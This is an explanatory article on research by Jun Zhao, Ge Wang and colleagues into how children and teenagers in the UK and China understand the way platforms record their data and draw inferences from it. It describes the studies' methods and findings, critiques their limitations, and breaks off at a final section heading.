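# Jun Zhao and Ge Wang's research on how children understand datafication and algorithmic inference

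## What datafication is, and what was known about children's understanding of it

Jun Zhao and Ge Wang are computer scientists who study what children know and think about online services that record their behaviour and draw conclusions from it. They did most of this work together at the University of Oxford. For their main study, *‘Don’t make assumptions about me!’* (2022), Wang, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 48 UK children aged 7 to 13 about YouTube.

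One of those children said that if you only watch "yr7 videos", YouTube would probably guess that you are a kid. Year 7 is the first year of secondary school in England, when pupils are 11 or 12. A girl might spend an afternoon watching videos about starting Year 7 without ever entering her age. YouTube still has a record of what she watched, and its software can estimate from that record that she is about eleven. It then recommends more videos about secondary school, and perhaps shows her an advert for school bags.

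Datafication is the recording, tracking, combining, analysing and commercial use of what people do online. Sonia Livingstone, a media researcher at the London School of Economics, and her colleagues sort the data into three types, building on earlier work by the legal scholar Simone van der Hof. *Digital by Default* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri, 2020) defines them most fully. Data given are what a person supplies, usually knowingly, such as a name, a photograph or a comment under a video. Data traces are what people leave behind through their activity, mostly unintentionally, such as the girl's viewing history, her location, details of her tablet, and whatever websites collect through cookies, the small files they store in a browser. Inferred data, such as the girl's age being "about eleven", are what a company works out from the other two types, often with an algorithm and sometimes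 with data from elsewhere.

Data inference produces that estimate. It uses algorithms to estimate something about a person from data about them, and it covers much more than age. Wang and colleagues base its scope on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which includes estimates of a person's economic situation, health, reliability and movements.

A recommender system picks the girl's next videos. It chooses what to show a user largely from behavioural data, meaning records of what people did on the service. The list beside a YouTube video draws on that video's genre, other videos by the same creator and the viewer's own history. A system can recommend a second Year 7 video without inferring or storing the viewer's age, because people who watched the first tended to watch the second, so it is hard for anyone outside the company to tell what the system has inferred about a given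 child.

The girl's data may also come from more than one place. If she looks at uniforms on a shop's website, an advertising company may follow her from there to other sites. This is cross-platform tracking, which means collecting or combining data about one person across different services.

### Disclosure and inference

Privacy advice for children is mostly about disclosure: they are told not to give their address to strangers, not to share their password, and to think before they post. This advice assumes that somebody asks for information and the child can refuse. But a video service can infer that a girl is eleven from what she watches, without asking her age, so she has no chance to refuse. She could give up the videos or watch without signing in, which would remove only some of the traces she leaves.

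A child knows what she has disclosed and can lie, but she does not know what a company has inferred about her. The inference may also be wrong. If a nine-year-old shares a tablet with an older brother, the software may estimate her age as eleven, and that estimate will shape what she sees just as a correct one would. One child told Wang and colleagues that school had taught pupils not to give out their age and personal details, but that the child did not know what to do about "these subtle movements from YouTube".

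The Oxford researchers use this to argue that children have some say in which data a platform collects, but none in what it does with the data afterwards. They therefore treat inference as a threat to autonomy as well as to privacy. Their later work pursues data autonomy, a person's ability to understand and have a say in how services process data about them and what those services infer. Some uses of inference can benefit a child. For example, a service that correctly recognises that a user is eleven can keep gambling adverts away from her. But she still has no say in how the company uses its estimate of her age.

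A US statute restricts the online collection of personal information from children under 13, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the profiling of children. Wang and colleagues argue that large platforms have avoided such rules by setting a minimum age of 13, although younger children use them. They cite a 2021 report by the child-protection organisation Thorn, in which 45% of US children under 13 were on Facebook.

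### From children's apps to children's understanding

Before her research on children, Zhao spent her doctorate and the first decade of her career in computational biology, helping biologists analyse genetic data. In about 2015, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Jun Zhao*, she and her colleagues began to examine the data that free mobile apps send out, and found that even apps that teach toddlers the alphabet were sending large amounts to outside companies without users' knowledge or consent.

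*Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2018), by Binns, Lyngs, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 959,000 apps from the US and UK Google Play stores. Most contained at least one third-party tracker, which lets a company other than the app's maker identify users and follow their behaviour across services. A few companies' trackers accounted for much of the total, and children's apps and news apps were among those with the most trackers. Counting trackers cannot show what these companies concluded about a child, or whether the child knew the trackers were there.

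Zhao studied the second of those questions in KOALA (Kids Online Anonymity and Lifelong Autonomy), a project on how children under 11 think about privacy. Wang co-authored its first large study while at University College London, then moved to Oxford for a doctorate on data tools for children and families, supervised by Zhao and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. After a fellowship at Stanford, she joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2025. According to her page *Ge "Tiffany" Wang*, her group there works on AI that supports people's autonomy, especially children's.

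Zhao now leads the Oxford Child-Centred AI Design Lab. Her page *Research Age-Appropriate AI for Children at Oxford University* lists three strands of work: designing responsible AI for children, studying how AI affects them, and helping regulators write rules specific to children. The lab interviews children, builds prototypes with them and advises developers and policymakers. Its recent projects include an open-source framework for evaluating language models that offer help to parents, according to the lab's review *The Year of 2025*.

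### What earlier studies found

When KOALA began, there was little earlier research on this age group. *Children’s understanding of personal data and privacy online*, a systematic mapping of research from 2007 to 2019, found very few studies that included younger children.

One of the few came from the United States. Kumar, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *‘No Telling Passcodes Out Because They’re Private’*, interviewed 26 children aged 5 to 11 from 18 families around Washington, D.C. They also played a card game with most of the children, in which an imaginary friend with a new tablet faced six situations, such as a message from a stranger or a friend asking for a password. The children had rules for these situations. Most would tell a parent, or refuse, if an unknown person asked for an address. But they did not always follow their rules, and seven gave away at least part of a real password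 during the interview. Many followed the rules more from fear of getting into trouble than from worry about information.

Several things the children listed as sensitive, including the YouTube videos they had watched, would also interest a company, but the children usually thought of the danger as a person. One ten-year-old put a password on her iPad so that friends could not see her viewing history and laugh at it. The children who understood that the medium itself changes who can see something were mostly ten or older. The one exception was an eight-year-old who had read a privacy notice and reported that YouTube "will be watching what you're watching".

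In *‘I make up a silly name’*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the same contrast more directly. They ran 12 focus groups with 29 UK children aged 6 to 10, and told them three stories about Bertie, an eight-year-old koala who likes his tablet. In one, Bertie has to enter personal information in a pop-up before he can continue a game. In another, a new video appears automatically after the one he was watching. In the last, an app passes his data to other companies.

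The pop-up put 11 of the 12 groups on their guard, and every child would have told someone or got rid of the app. The new video alarmed almost nobody. Seven groups attributed it to autoplay, the function that starts another video when one ends, and nine suggested that Bertie play it and see. Only three connected it with personalised recommendations, and when one child who did was asked how she knew, she answered "not sure". The same children responded to both stories on the same afternoon. The stories differed in whether anything on the screen asked for information, which is close to the distinction between disclosure and inference, and the children were competent only with disclosure.

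The children cared about tracking once they could see it. When the story card showed the data leaving, all of them said that Bertie should stop using the app, and that in his place they would give up their own favourite apps. That promise is easy to make in a focus group, and their remarks about apps they really used suggest otherwise. Two ten-year-olds trusted a talking-cat game because they had played it for a year or more and nothing had happened to them. Many children also used the word "hacking", which could mean a stolen account, a burglary, or an app following someone's location. The word was often enough to make a child stop, but it didn't explain who was collecting the data or why.

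Stoilova and colleagues offer some evidence on whether children's understanding improves with age, from 28 focus groups with 169 children aged 11 to 16 at six UK secondary schools. The researchers separated three settings in which privacy matters: among people the child knows, in institutions such as schools, and in commerce. The children were skilled at managing privacy among people they knew. They untagged photographs, kept several accounts and gave false details where it suited them. They also knew a fair amount about commerce, and most understood that companies target them with adverts and that the adverts they saw reflected their earlier searches. Few recognised that the same process was reshaping the rest of what they saw online. Most were surprised that companies gather data such as the time a person spends on a page, or that anyone would pay for it. One boy of 11 or 12 asked, "Why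 would somebody want to track me down?"

The authors propose that children first learn about privacy among people and then apply those lessons to companies, where they fit badly. Some children talked as if a false name or a private browsing window, which is enough to thwart a parent, would also thwart a business. Others trusted an app because their friends had it. This also explains the pattern in the two younger samples, where children had a vivid idea of the stranger but not of the company.

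The three studies should be read cautiously as evidence of how children's understanding develops with age, because they used different methods in two countries and none followed the same children over time. Understanding also varied by school as well as age. Stoilova and colleagues found pupils at some schools noticeably better informed than at others, apparently where teachers had made a concerted effort. Time online seems to help less. Wang and colleagues cite a project with over 200 children aged 8 to 12 in which repeated exposure to datafication did not by itself produce knowledge of it.

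### Critical algorithmic literacy

If children do not learn about inference from experience, someone has to teach them, and has to decide what to teach. The Oxford researchers base their answer on critical algorithmic literacy, the ability to understand how algorithms work and to question what they do and whom they serve. Dasgupta and Hill (2020) set out the idea in *Designing for Critical Algorithmic Literacies*, using a decade of work on Scratch, a programming language for children with a large online community. They draw on three "frames" that Yasmin Kafai, Chris Proctor and Debora Lui had proposed for computational thinking in general.

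The cognitive frame concerns understanding the concepts. The girl watching Year 7 videos would know that YouTube stores her viewing history and that software uses it to select more videos. The situated frame concerns learning in settings the child cares about, so that she recognises the process in her own recommendations and not only in a lesson. The critical frame concerns the larger structures behind the process: who decided how the software should work, who earns money from it, and what happens to children when its inferences about them are wrong.

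Dasgupta and Hill give a good example of children getting that far. They gave Scratch users programming blocks that could read the site's own statistics, and one user built a project to calculate what share of the community had seen a given piece of work. Users commenting on it noticed that one popular project had more views than the site had accounts. They worked out that the number of views is not the number of viewers, and that somebody must have chosen how to count. Another young user pointed out that a single line of code would be enough to shut newcomers out of a game. These children already liked to program, and the site let them look at its data. YouTube offers the girl in August nothing comparable, and Dasgupta and Hill say that few young people develop such literacy because so many of the algorithms are invisible.

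Wang and colleagues use the frames mainly to interpret what children say. They argue that most digital literacy teaching has covered privacy and online safety but hardly touched on how algorithms process data. The frames let them distinguish a child who does not know that a service keeps her viewing history from one who knows but has never connected it with what appears on her own screen. The frames also include a judgement about what children ought to think. A child who understands that she is exchanging data for videos, and is content with that, can be classed as insufficiently critical when she may simply disagree with the researchers.

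## Interviews with 48 UK children about YouTube

Wang and colleagues wanted to hear children talk about inference, which earlier studies had barely covered. They chose YouTube because most children already knew it well. In November and December 2021 they interviewed 23 boys and 25 girls individually, for about an hour each. The children were 7 to 13 years old, with a mean age of 10, and only three were 13. Most had heard about the study through a school newsletter. All but two took part online, on whichever device they normally used for YouTube, and a parent helped with the setup and then left.

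Each interview began with the child showing the researchers on YouTube how they would find a favourite video, how they would look for one on a particular topic, and how they decided what to watch when a video ended. During these tasks the children encountered the suggestions under the search box, adverts, autoplay and the list of recommended videos, which are most of the places where YouTube uses behavioural data. The researchers asked about each one as it appeared.

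Then the children watched two videos about a ten-year-old called Lola, each about a minute and a half long. In the first, Lola learns that YouTube is a "magic pot" that needs bottles of elixir to do its magic. The bottles stand for data, such as the videos she has watched, her searches, the websites she has visited, her list of friends and her location. In the second, she learns that YouTube can use the elixir, some of which comes from other sites, to recommend videos, work out things about her personal life and pick adverts for her. After each video, the researchers showed the child screenshots from it and asked whether what YouTube did surprised them and whether they were happy about it. The interview ended with an open conversation about what the child thought and needed.

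The study's numbers come from sorting what the children said in interviews, not from a questionnaire. Wang and Zhao independently labelled the same half of the transcripts by theme, then merged their labels into one list. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, which researchers usually regard as good. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang then labelled the other half alone. The study's counts show how many children mentioned something, and others may have known it without saying so.

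### What the children knew about their data

The children felt in charge of what they watched. Forty-one of the 48 said they chose their own search terms, regardless of what YouTube suggested. But 29 normally let autoplay run, and only 11 knew how to turn it off. Nineteen children had their own accounts, and at least 16 of those children were below YouTube's minimum age of 13.

All 48 children knew that YouTube records what they watch and search for, and none of them minded. "Of course they would need that to provide videos for us," one said. The children mostly judged a piece of data by whether they could see what YouTube needed it for. They could not see how their location would help YouTube find them a video, so many assumed that YouTube did not collect it.

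The children regarded their location, age and gender as personal, but most did not think of their viewing history that way. One child defined personal data as whatever is not already on the platform, which would mean that data stops being personal once YouTube has it. Thirty-two of the 48 thought that YouTube owned their behavioural data or had rights to it, in one case because YouTube provides the videos. A company could use this data to estimate the age and gender that the children wanted to keep private.

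Most children thought YouTube used their data only to give them better videos, and some had noticed Amazon or a game store doing the same. Seven mentioned making money from data. They mostly explained this indirectly, saying that better recommendations attract more viewers, who bring in more money. Children who saw it this way generally thought it fair, and one called it "a win-win situation".

The children knew least about where their data went. Most believed YouTube's data stayed with YouTube, and only five could explain how data might pass from one platform to another. Twenty-two thought Google made such sharing possible. One of them pointed out that Google owns YouTube and concluded that using a different search engine would stop the tracking. Another child compared data to footprints, which people leave only in the places they visit. Nineteen thought they could delete their data by uninstalling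 the apps, which would work only if companies kept the data in the apps.

### How they pictured inference

Most children described data inference as guessing. Some added that YouTube would sort people into groups, and a few thought it could find out exact facts, such as a child's name or the parents' jobs. Most believed some kind of machine did this, but only 11 had some awareness that algorithms were involved. Many of those 11 thought of an algorithm as a set of fixed rules. When the researchers asked why YouTube might show boys and girls different things, they tended to assume somebody had set it up that way.

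Recommender systems rarely work this way. They use patterns in what people watch, so one may recommend make-up videos to a gymnastics fan even though nobody wrote a rule about girls. A child who imagines a fixed rule will expect the stereotype to disappear once somebody deletes the rule.

The children also thought that YouTube bases its guesses only on what they do on YouTube. According to Wang and colleagues, none of them mentioned data from other websites as a source, although they had just watched a short video in which Lola learned about it. One child doubted that YouTube could use such data, then admitted never having thought about it. At least one child was a partial exception, wondering whether YouTube used purchases on another website to pick its videos.

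The researchers identify three gaps in the children's knowledge. The children did not recognise who processes their data and how, did not realise that data travel between platforms, and did not see the data as their own.

### What they thought was fair

The researchers used two scenarios to ask about fairness. In one, YouTube shows different children adverts for things at different prices. In the other, it advertises Barbie dolls and make-up to girls, and science books and robotic toys to boys.

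The children objected strongly, for several reasons. One child, who thought the price example implied that some people should spend more than others, said, "Don't make assumptions about me!" Another said guesses based on gender were stereotypes and could be wrong. Some objected to the secrecy, and one compared YouTube to someone who enters a house and takes things without the owner knowing. One child found the exchange unequal, because YouTube could use what it learned but the child might have no use for the videos. Others said YouTube's job was to provide videos and it didn't need to know about their lives.

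A company could not meet all these objections with one change. More accurate inferences would satisfy the child who worried about wrong guesses but make things worse for a child who felt spied on. Telling users about the practice would end the secrecy but leave the price differences in place.

When the researchers asked the same children about their own use of YouTube, much of this criticism disappeared. One child had seen no stereotypical content and doubted that YouTube was doing it. Another had never thought about it and now found it "pretty scary". Most went back to saying that YouTube learns about people to improve its service. Many did not care because they expected no effect on their lives, including the child who had called the exchange unequal, who said, "It's not gonna influence me in any way". A child with direct experience was more wary. The child's parents had been planning work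 on their house and had perhaps searched for something about it, and then they started getting calls from agencies that seemed to know they owned it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the children could criticise inference in a story but could not relate that criticism to their everyday experience. They lacked situated understanding, in the terms of critical algorithmic literacy. The case of the child whose parents got the calls supports this conclusion.

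Many of the other answers, though, are consistent with each other. The scenarios were about adverts that treat children unequally, while the children's own experience was largely of videos they enjoyed. Thirty-eight described their experience of YouTube as positive and none as negative. A child can object to unequal adverts and still be happy with recommendations. The child who had seen no stereotypes may also have been right, since the researchers did not check what YouTube had inferred about any of the 48. Children can hardly check for themselves, because a girl sees her own adverts and not her brother's, whereas the scenarios let her compare the two. The researchers do not say how many children responded differently the second time, so the size of the contrast is unknown.

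### What they wanted to change

Some children turned off location tracking or adjusted their privacy settings, but they knew of almost nothing they could do about how YouTube used data it already had. A few had tried reading the terms of service but found little about this.

Forty-six of the 48 children wanted to be able to stop uses of their data that they did not know about. Forty-one wanted information about how companies process their data, such as why a particular video or advert had appeared. Some wanted to see YouTube's profile of them, if it had one, and one of these children hoped to find mistakes in it. Another wanted settings to control what YouTube could learn and from which data. But 45 doubted that platforms would change, and 37 said this was because companies care more about money. One thought that only a law would make a difference.

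That 37 is hard to reconcile with the seven who had mentioned making money from data. Most of the children evidently knew that YouTube is a business. They may not have realised that their data help it earn money, or they may not have thought to say so when talking about recommendations. The figure of seven is therefore weak evidence of how many understood the connection.

### How far the answers can be trusted

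The children talked about inference just after watching a video that described it, so their answers cannot show how many would have thought of it unprompted. A child who said that YouTube "guesses" may have been repeating what Lola had learned. The children also expressed their wish for control after watching the same videos. Some of the questions may also have pushed them towards criticism. For example, the authors report asking the children to weigh YouTube "trying to learn so much about them" against the videos it offered.

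The research company Revealing Reality interviewed parents and children for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In *Towards a better digital future*, the company reports that people's views on data privacy were often inconsistent, and that rewording a question could reverse them.

Wang and colleagues accept that children may have adapted their answers to the questions and the setting, and that the metaphors and the researchers' own stance could have influenced them. They say they told the children there were no right answers, chose their words carefully, and wanted to find out what children could and could not recognise. They also concede that the scenarios were simplified fictions and may have drawn attention to bias. They chose biased examples because such bias is still very common in recommender systems. That is a good reason to include them,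 but the study also needed a harmless example, such as YouTube correctly guessing that a child has taken up the guitar and suggesting lessons. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the children objected to inference itself or to discrimination.

The families lived mostly around London and near a university city, and parents who volunteer for such a study may be unusually interested in data. Some children said their parents talked to them about data or had set up their privacy settings. The authors think the sample was probably more digitally literate than the general population. If so, the gaps in knowledge are likely to be wider among UK children as a whole, but the demand for control could be weaker.

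The authors also report "no strong differences" by age, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four seven-year-olds, four eight-year-olds and three thirteen-year-olds. Even comparing the younger and older halves, with 24 children in each, could reveal only large differences. If 12 of the younger children and 18 of the older ones had known a particular fact, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The authors suspect that family and school matter more than age. They noticed that children who had discussed data at home or in lessons explained it better, but they did not collect this information systematically.

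### Do children own their data?

Ownership is the most doubtful of the three knowledge gaps. Wang and colleagues treat the 32 children who said YouTube owned their behavioural data as failing to recognise that they owned it themselves. But UK law does not make children the owners either. In March 2020 Baroness Barran said in a written government answer that ownership was "unlikely to be a workable concept" for personal data (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection*, 2020). An earlier minister had told the House of Lords that the Data Protection Act 1998 did not use the concept at all (Hansard, 2001).

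The law gives people specific rights over their data. The ICO's *What rights do children have* lists the rights to get a copy of one's data, have mistakes corrected, have data erased, restrict its use in some circumstances, and take it to another service. Children have the same rights as adults, according to the ICO's *Using children's information*. These rights cover a viewing history that a company can link to a particular child, just as they cover a home address.

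The children who said that YouTube had rights to their data were therefore partly correct, since a company may process personal data if it meets the legal conditions. Whether they knew that they had rights too would matter more in practice, but the researchers do not report asking about this. A child who thinks that her viewing history belongs to YouTube has little reason to ask for a copy or request its deletion, and one who relies on uninstalling the app will think that she has already deleted it. The researchers also want to change who controls data, and disagreeing with them about that is not a lack of knowledge.

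### What children say and what they do

Revealing Reality has followed a group of 30 children for the ICO since 2024, replacing those who leave. Its researchers film the children at home, watch them use their devices and examine the apps. *Children's data lives, in their own words* warns that it would be easy to ask children about data, take their answers "at face value" and conclude that children do not care about it. Children find data hard to talk about, so the researchers start with friends, entertainment or shopping and look for how data is involved.

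This warning is relevant to the children who told Wang and colleagues that they did not care. In the first year's report, Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives*, children aged 9 to 17 found it hard to imagine what companies might do with their data, and worried more about being embarrassed in front of friends. Many felt they had to hand over data to join the apps their friends used. Such children may sound indifferent because refusing seems impossible.

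The same caution applies to children's strong objections. The children in the YouTube study were firm about keeping their location private, but many in Revealing Reality's sample shared their live location with friends and family through apps. Sharing a location with a friend is different from giving it to YouTube, but the app's company also handles it. One ten-year-old did not mind Google having his location, because he did not think it would do anything "shady".

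Revealing Reality's *Children's Data Lives* (2025) reports that by the second year of the study, most of the children could explain that their feeds reflected what they had liked, watched or searched for. They rarely thought about how this worked, and did not connect their feeds with the data agreements they had accepted. Older children generally explained algorithms more clearly and confidently, which is another reason to doubt that age makes little difference, although this sample included children up to 17. However, one 11-year-old could describe how TikTok tests a video on a small audience before showing it to more people. He had looked into it because he wanted more viewers for his own YouTube channel.

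A draft of the third year's report, again titled *Children's Data Lives*, describes a 12-year-old, Shiv, who used Microsoft's browser every day to search for things like "top rated mattresses". Each search earned him points towards money to spend in the game Roblox. The researchers calculated that he would need almost three hours of these tasks to earn a voucher worth about £5. He suggested that Microsoft might be giving out the points to "give back to the community". When one task asked him to search for a film he would like to see, he picked one at random, so he did not think his answer mattered as data.

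## A replication in China, and teenagers exploring their own data

A year after the YouTube interviews, Wang and Zhao repeated them in China with Yumeng Zhu and Yan Li, two education researchers from Zhejiang University. For *It's Like How Mom Cooks for You* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), they interviewed 18 boys and 18 girls aged 11 to 14 in and around Hangzhou in October and November 2022. They recruited the children through IT classes at local schools and met them in person.

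The interviews followed the UK procedure of practical tasks and two short films. But each child used a familiar video service, such as Bilibili or Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, because China blocks Google's services, including YouTube, and has many competing video services. The researchers also explained datafication before showing the films, because the Chinese word for it closely resembles the word for digitalisation.

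In the new films, Lola becomes Luoluo, who is 12, and the magic pot becomes a cooking pot. Luoluo's data are the ingredients, and the platform turns them into dishes by following recipes, like a chef who learns people's tastes from what they often eat. The second film again introduces inference and data from other apps.

### Similar gaps in knowledge

Twenty-three of the 36 children thought that their behavioural data belonged to the platforms or to the people who upload videos, a similar proportion to the UK study. One child argued that uploaders work hard on their videos and added, "The fact that you watched these videos doesn't make them yours?" The child was right about the videos, but the researchers were asking about the record of who had watched them. Some of the 23 may therefore have been answering about the videos rather than the data.

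Twelve children equated private information with secrets. One objected to a platform knowing what phone they used because that was a secret, while another did not mind sharing their location because it was not a secret.

Twenty-nine children thought that data stayed on the platform that collected it. One had heard from a parent that Douyin and Bilibili were "enemies" and concluded that they would not share data. Another believed that a platform collects nothing from people who have not signed in, which was why the child's grandfather had forbidden an account. This belief matters because 15 of the children used the platforms without signing in. Thirty-one shared a device with relatives, whose viewing may be mixed with theirs.

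Thirty-two children said platforms collected data only to give them a better service. The child whose remark gave the paper its title compared this to a mother's cooking, where you get chicken soup every day if you tell her nothing. But Zhu and colleagues report that almost all the children knew platforms make money this way. Fourteen mentioned "traffic", a popular Chinese term for the audience numbers that influencers and platforms turn into income. The children regarded the money as the price of good videos, and one called the arrangement "a win-win", as a UK child had.

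Almost all of the children thought that a video platform infers only which videos a person likes. They thought differently about "Big Data", which they knew from textbooks, the news and the Covid-19 contact-tracing app. One child said that Big Data could find out your age, your school and where your parents work. At least some of the children therefore knew that software can infer personal details, but had not connected this with the apps they used to watch videos. All of the children thought well of Big Data, and some said they would gladly give up their data to help others.

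### Fair if accurate

Zhu and colleagues asked about adverts that show dolls to girls and robotic toys to boys, and about adverts that use pink to appeal to girls. The UK children had objected strongly to a similar example, but the children in Hangzhou mostly had no complaint. "They predict that girls might like dolls so they give them that," one said. Another thought inference was fair "as long as their predictions are accurate", and added that most boys do prefer sport. These children thought of inference as prediction, and didn't think an accurate prediction wronged anyone.

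Only two children thought that inference could be unfair. One had heard from a parent that WeChat, a messaging app, showed adverts for BMW cars to some people and not to others, and said, "It's like looking down upon people." The parent was probably right, since Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that WeChat selects adverts partly by users' estimated income and social status. More accurate inference would not solve this problem, because a family that sees no BMW adverts has more reason to feel looked down on if the software has correctly judged that it cannot afford a BMW.

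The other children also didn't judge inference by accuracy alone. The child who called accurate predictions fair later wanted a law to stop companies trying to find out whether people are ill, having heard that the search company Baidu sent fake hospital adverts to sick people. That law would forbid even accurate guesses. Another child would be "creeped out" if platforms learned about more than interests. Seven children asked for legislation, and one threatened to call the police if a company sold data without the child's knowledge. The children had mostly judged inference by its effect on their video recommendations, and they became much less relaxed once the researchers raised other uses.

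### Is the difference cultural?

Zhu and colleagues partly attribute the children's attitudes to Chinese culture. They describe a pragmatism that values useful results over abstract principles, and a Confucian tradition that regards a person first as a member of a family or community. Schools and news media also present data technology as good for the country. One child complained that lessons on Big Data consisted of definitions to write down in exams. Zhu and colleagues accept that the children's limited knowledge of what inference can do may also be part of the explanation.

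These influences are plausible, but the study did not measure how pragmatic or collectivist the children were. It also differed from the UK study in several ways that could have produced the same contrast. The cooking metaphor may have encouraged the children to judge by accuracy, because a cook who guesses what you like is doing a good job. The examples were milder than the UK scenario in which children saw different prices. The children met the researchers through their schools, where they had learned to speak well of Big Data, whereas nearly all the UK children took part online. The Chinese children were also older on average, although one might expect older children to be more critical. Hangzhou is home to some of China's largest technology companies, and the authors suspect that families there are more positive about technology than most.

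The authors say they do not intend a cross-cultural comparison, but they describe "distinct patterns" when comparing their results with studies from other countries, and an explanation based on Chinese culture needs such a comparison. To test that explanation, researchers would have to show children of the same age in both countries the same films and examples. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because most UK children stopped objecting when talking about their own use of YouTube.

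### A map of a teenager's own viewing

The children in both countries judged inferences about a fictional girl. In a later study, teenagers explored their own viewing histories with a tool called Algorithmic Mirror. Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, including Zhao but not Wang, tested it with 27 participants aged 12 to 16 between July and September 2025 (*Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling*, 2026). Sixteen participants lived in Japan, four in the UK, four elsewhere in Europe and three in other countries.

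Each participant asked YouTube, TikTok or Netflix for a copy of their viewing history, using a right under European data protection law. Some copies arrived within hours and others took weeks. The participants then uploaded the files, which listed between 100 and 60,000 videos each.

The files contain little information, and TikTok's give only a web address and a time for each video. The tool therefore looks up captions, transcripts or film descriptions, and a language model rewrites them as short summaries of similar length. The developers added the rewriting because the software had been grouping videos by the style of their text instead of by subject. Their first maps separated the videos by platform, since TikTok captions are full of emoji and hashtags while Netflix descriptions are tidy paragraphs.

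A second model converts each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, a TikTok clip about basketball training and a Netflix film about a basketball team would get similar lists even if their summaries shared few words. Another program reduces each list to two numbers, which give the video's position on a flat map. It is designed to keep similar videos close together, though no flat map can preserve all the original distances.

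The participant sees a field of dots, coloured by platform, with topic labels written by a language model. The most common topics appear first, and zooming in reveals smaller topics and then individual videos. A slider along the bottom replays the history, showing how interests appear, grow and fade over the years.

One participant, P2, found a group of videos on his map labelled "writing assistance", a subject he had not chosen to watch. He wondered whether YouTube's history includes adverts, which he said would "explain all the 'writing assistance' with Grammarly ads". Grammarly is a program that corrects people's writing. The tool had evidently summarised the adverts like any other video, grouped them by subject, and presented the group as one of his interests.

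This is a good example of how inference goes wrong. An advertiser paid to show P2 the videos, and the researchers' tool then treated them as evidence of what he liked. YouTube can presumably distinguish adverts from other videos, so the episode does not show that YouTube inferred that P2 was interested in writing.

### What the participants learned

Before they saw their maps, most participants knew that their viewing affected their recommendations, but they had hardly thought about how long platforms keep the data. P26 saw no point in TikTok saving last year's history, because she no longer watched the same things. Some of the files went back to 2015, when their owners were four or five years old. That platforms keep data this long is the study's most secure result, because the files came from the platforms themselves. Almost all the participants said afterwards that they were more aware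 of how much data platforms collect.

Participants also began to make their own inferences. P13 looked at the viewing history and suggested that its owner probably lived in Asia or somewhere else where Japanese culture is popular. P27 could see from six months of TikTok what had been going on in her life and how she had been feeling, which she found interesting but concerning.

The evidence on cross-platform tracking is weaker. Kondo and colleagues say that the combined map showed participants how companies can profile them across services. But only nine of the 27 uploaded data from more than one platform, and the researchers' tool combined the files. The map shows what a company could learn if it had all three histories, but it is not evidence that YouTube, TikTok and Netflix share them with one another. P2 thought it was "cool" that rivals share data, while the child in Hangzhou was sure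 that enemies would not. Neither study checked whether the companies in question do.

### Who accepted the profile

A few participants understood the process better and were still content with it. P7 thought everything was fine as it was. P1 often saw clips of a show on YouTube and wanted to know which Netflix title they came from, so she would have liked recommendations based on all her platforms. Others wanted to keep their platforms separate. P20 used each one for a different purpose, and P5 feared that old interests would follow him to a new platform when he was trying to find something different.

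P1 also complained about "how much of it is just so irrelevant to what I do". She could not remember watching half the videos recorded on her map, and concluded that they were what "the algorithm thinks I am". She liked the recommendations even though she did not recognise herself in the profile.

Participants had several reasons for rejecting a description. Some had scrolled through short videos without paying much attention and doubted that these revealed anything about them. P8 liked music, but the tool had attributed an interest in the piano to her. P22 had watched videos about the pressure on K-pop performers and pointed out that someone might conclude she was nervous about a performance of her own, which was not why she had watched them. P24 noticed an interest in comedy that she seemed to have outgrown, so her record could be correct but out of date.

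Kondo and colleagues conclude that teenagers care about control over their data mainly because they care about how others see them. Their participants talked a great deal about identity, but the tool encouraged this. It is called a mirror, it displays a person's interests over the years, and the researchers asked whether it showed them accurately. On *Algorithmic Mirror*, its recruitment page for the study, the Synthetic Society Lab had also told families that algorithms create hidden profiles of young people, so those who volunteered may already have been worried.

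The tool cannot help a child "See How Algorithms See Them", as the same page promised, because it has no access to the platforms' own profiles. It relies on what videos are about, whereas platforms can also use clicks, likes and scrolling. *Algorithmic Mirror*, a workshop submission by Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, more accurately describes the map as a "speculative" profile. When P1 says what the algorithm thinks she is, she is describing the researchers' reconstruction. Comparing the map with Google's My Ad Center, which shows users some of the company's own inferences, would have been a useful check.

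Each participant explored the map in a single session of about an hour, sometimes with friends or siblings who could hear their answers. There was no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether the map taught them more than an ordinary lesson would have. It also cannot show whether they remembered any of it a month later. The researchers did not measure whether anyone changed what they watched. According to the University of Oxford's profile of Zhao, nearly a hundred teenagers from Europe, Australia, North America and Japan took part in research of this kind. The published results cover fewer people, and *Algorithmic Mirror*, a workshop paper from April 2026, still reports on 27.

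### Three standards of fairness

The children and teenagers in the three studies judged inferences by different standards. Some of the UK children thought YouTube should not make assumptions about them at all. Most of the children in Hangzhou wanted the assumptions to be accurate. Several of the teenagers with maps cared whether they could accept the result as a description of themselves.

Suppose a video service infers from a girl's viewing that she gets nervous before performances. By the first standard, the inference is unfair even if it is true, because she came to watch videos, not to have her nerves assessed. By the second, it is fair if she really does get nervous. By the third, its fairness depends on her own view. She may get nervous but not want a company to define her by it, or she may have got over it.

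Each standard also requires a different remedy. A rule against inferring people's emotional states would satisfy the first. The second would need better evidence, which probably means collecting more data about her. The third would require letting her see and change the description. She might then delete something true, or add an interest in chess because she would like to be someone who plays it. She would accept the resulting profile, but it would predict her viewing less well.

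An interview study of 13- to 17-year-olds, described in The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds*, found that they regarded their personalised feeds as a reliable image of themselves. That would satisfy the second and third standards, but it doesn't settle whether the platform should have been gathering the information, because a person can accept a description and still object to how a company obtained it.

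Assigning one standard to each country or age group would be a mistake. A UK child also complained that guesses based on gender could be wrong, and the child in Hangzhou who praised accurate predictions wanted some of them banned. The answers depended heavily on the examples the researchers used. The UK children heard about unequal prices and the children in Hangzhou heard about pink adverts, while the teenagers saw maps of their own hobbies. If the maps had included an estimate of their parents' income, some of the teenagers might have told the researchers not to make assumptions about them.

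## Design workshops, prototypes and the case for data autonomy

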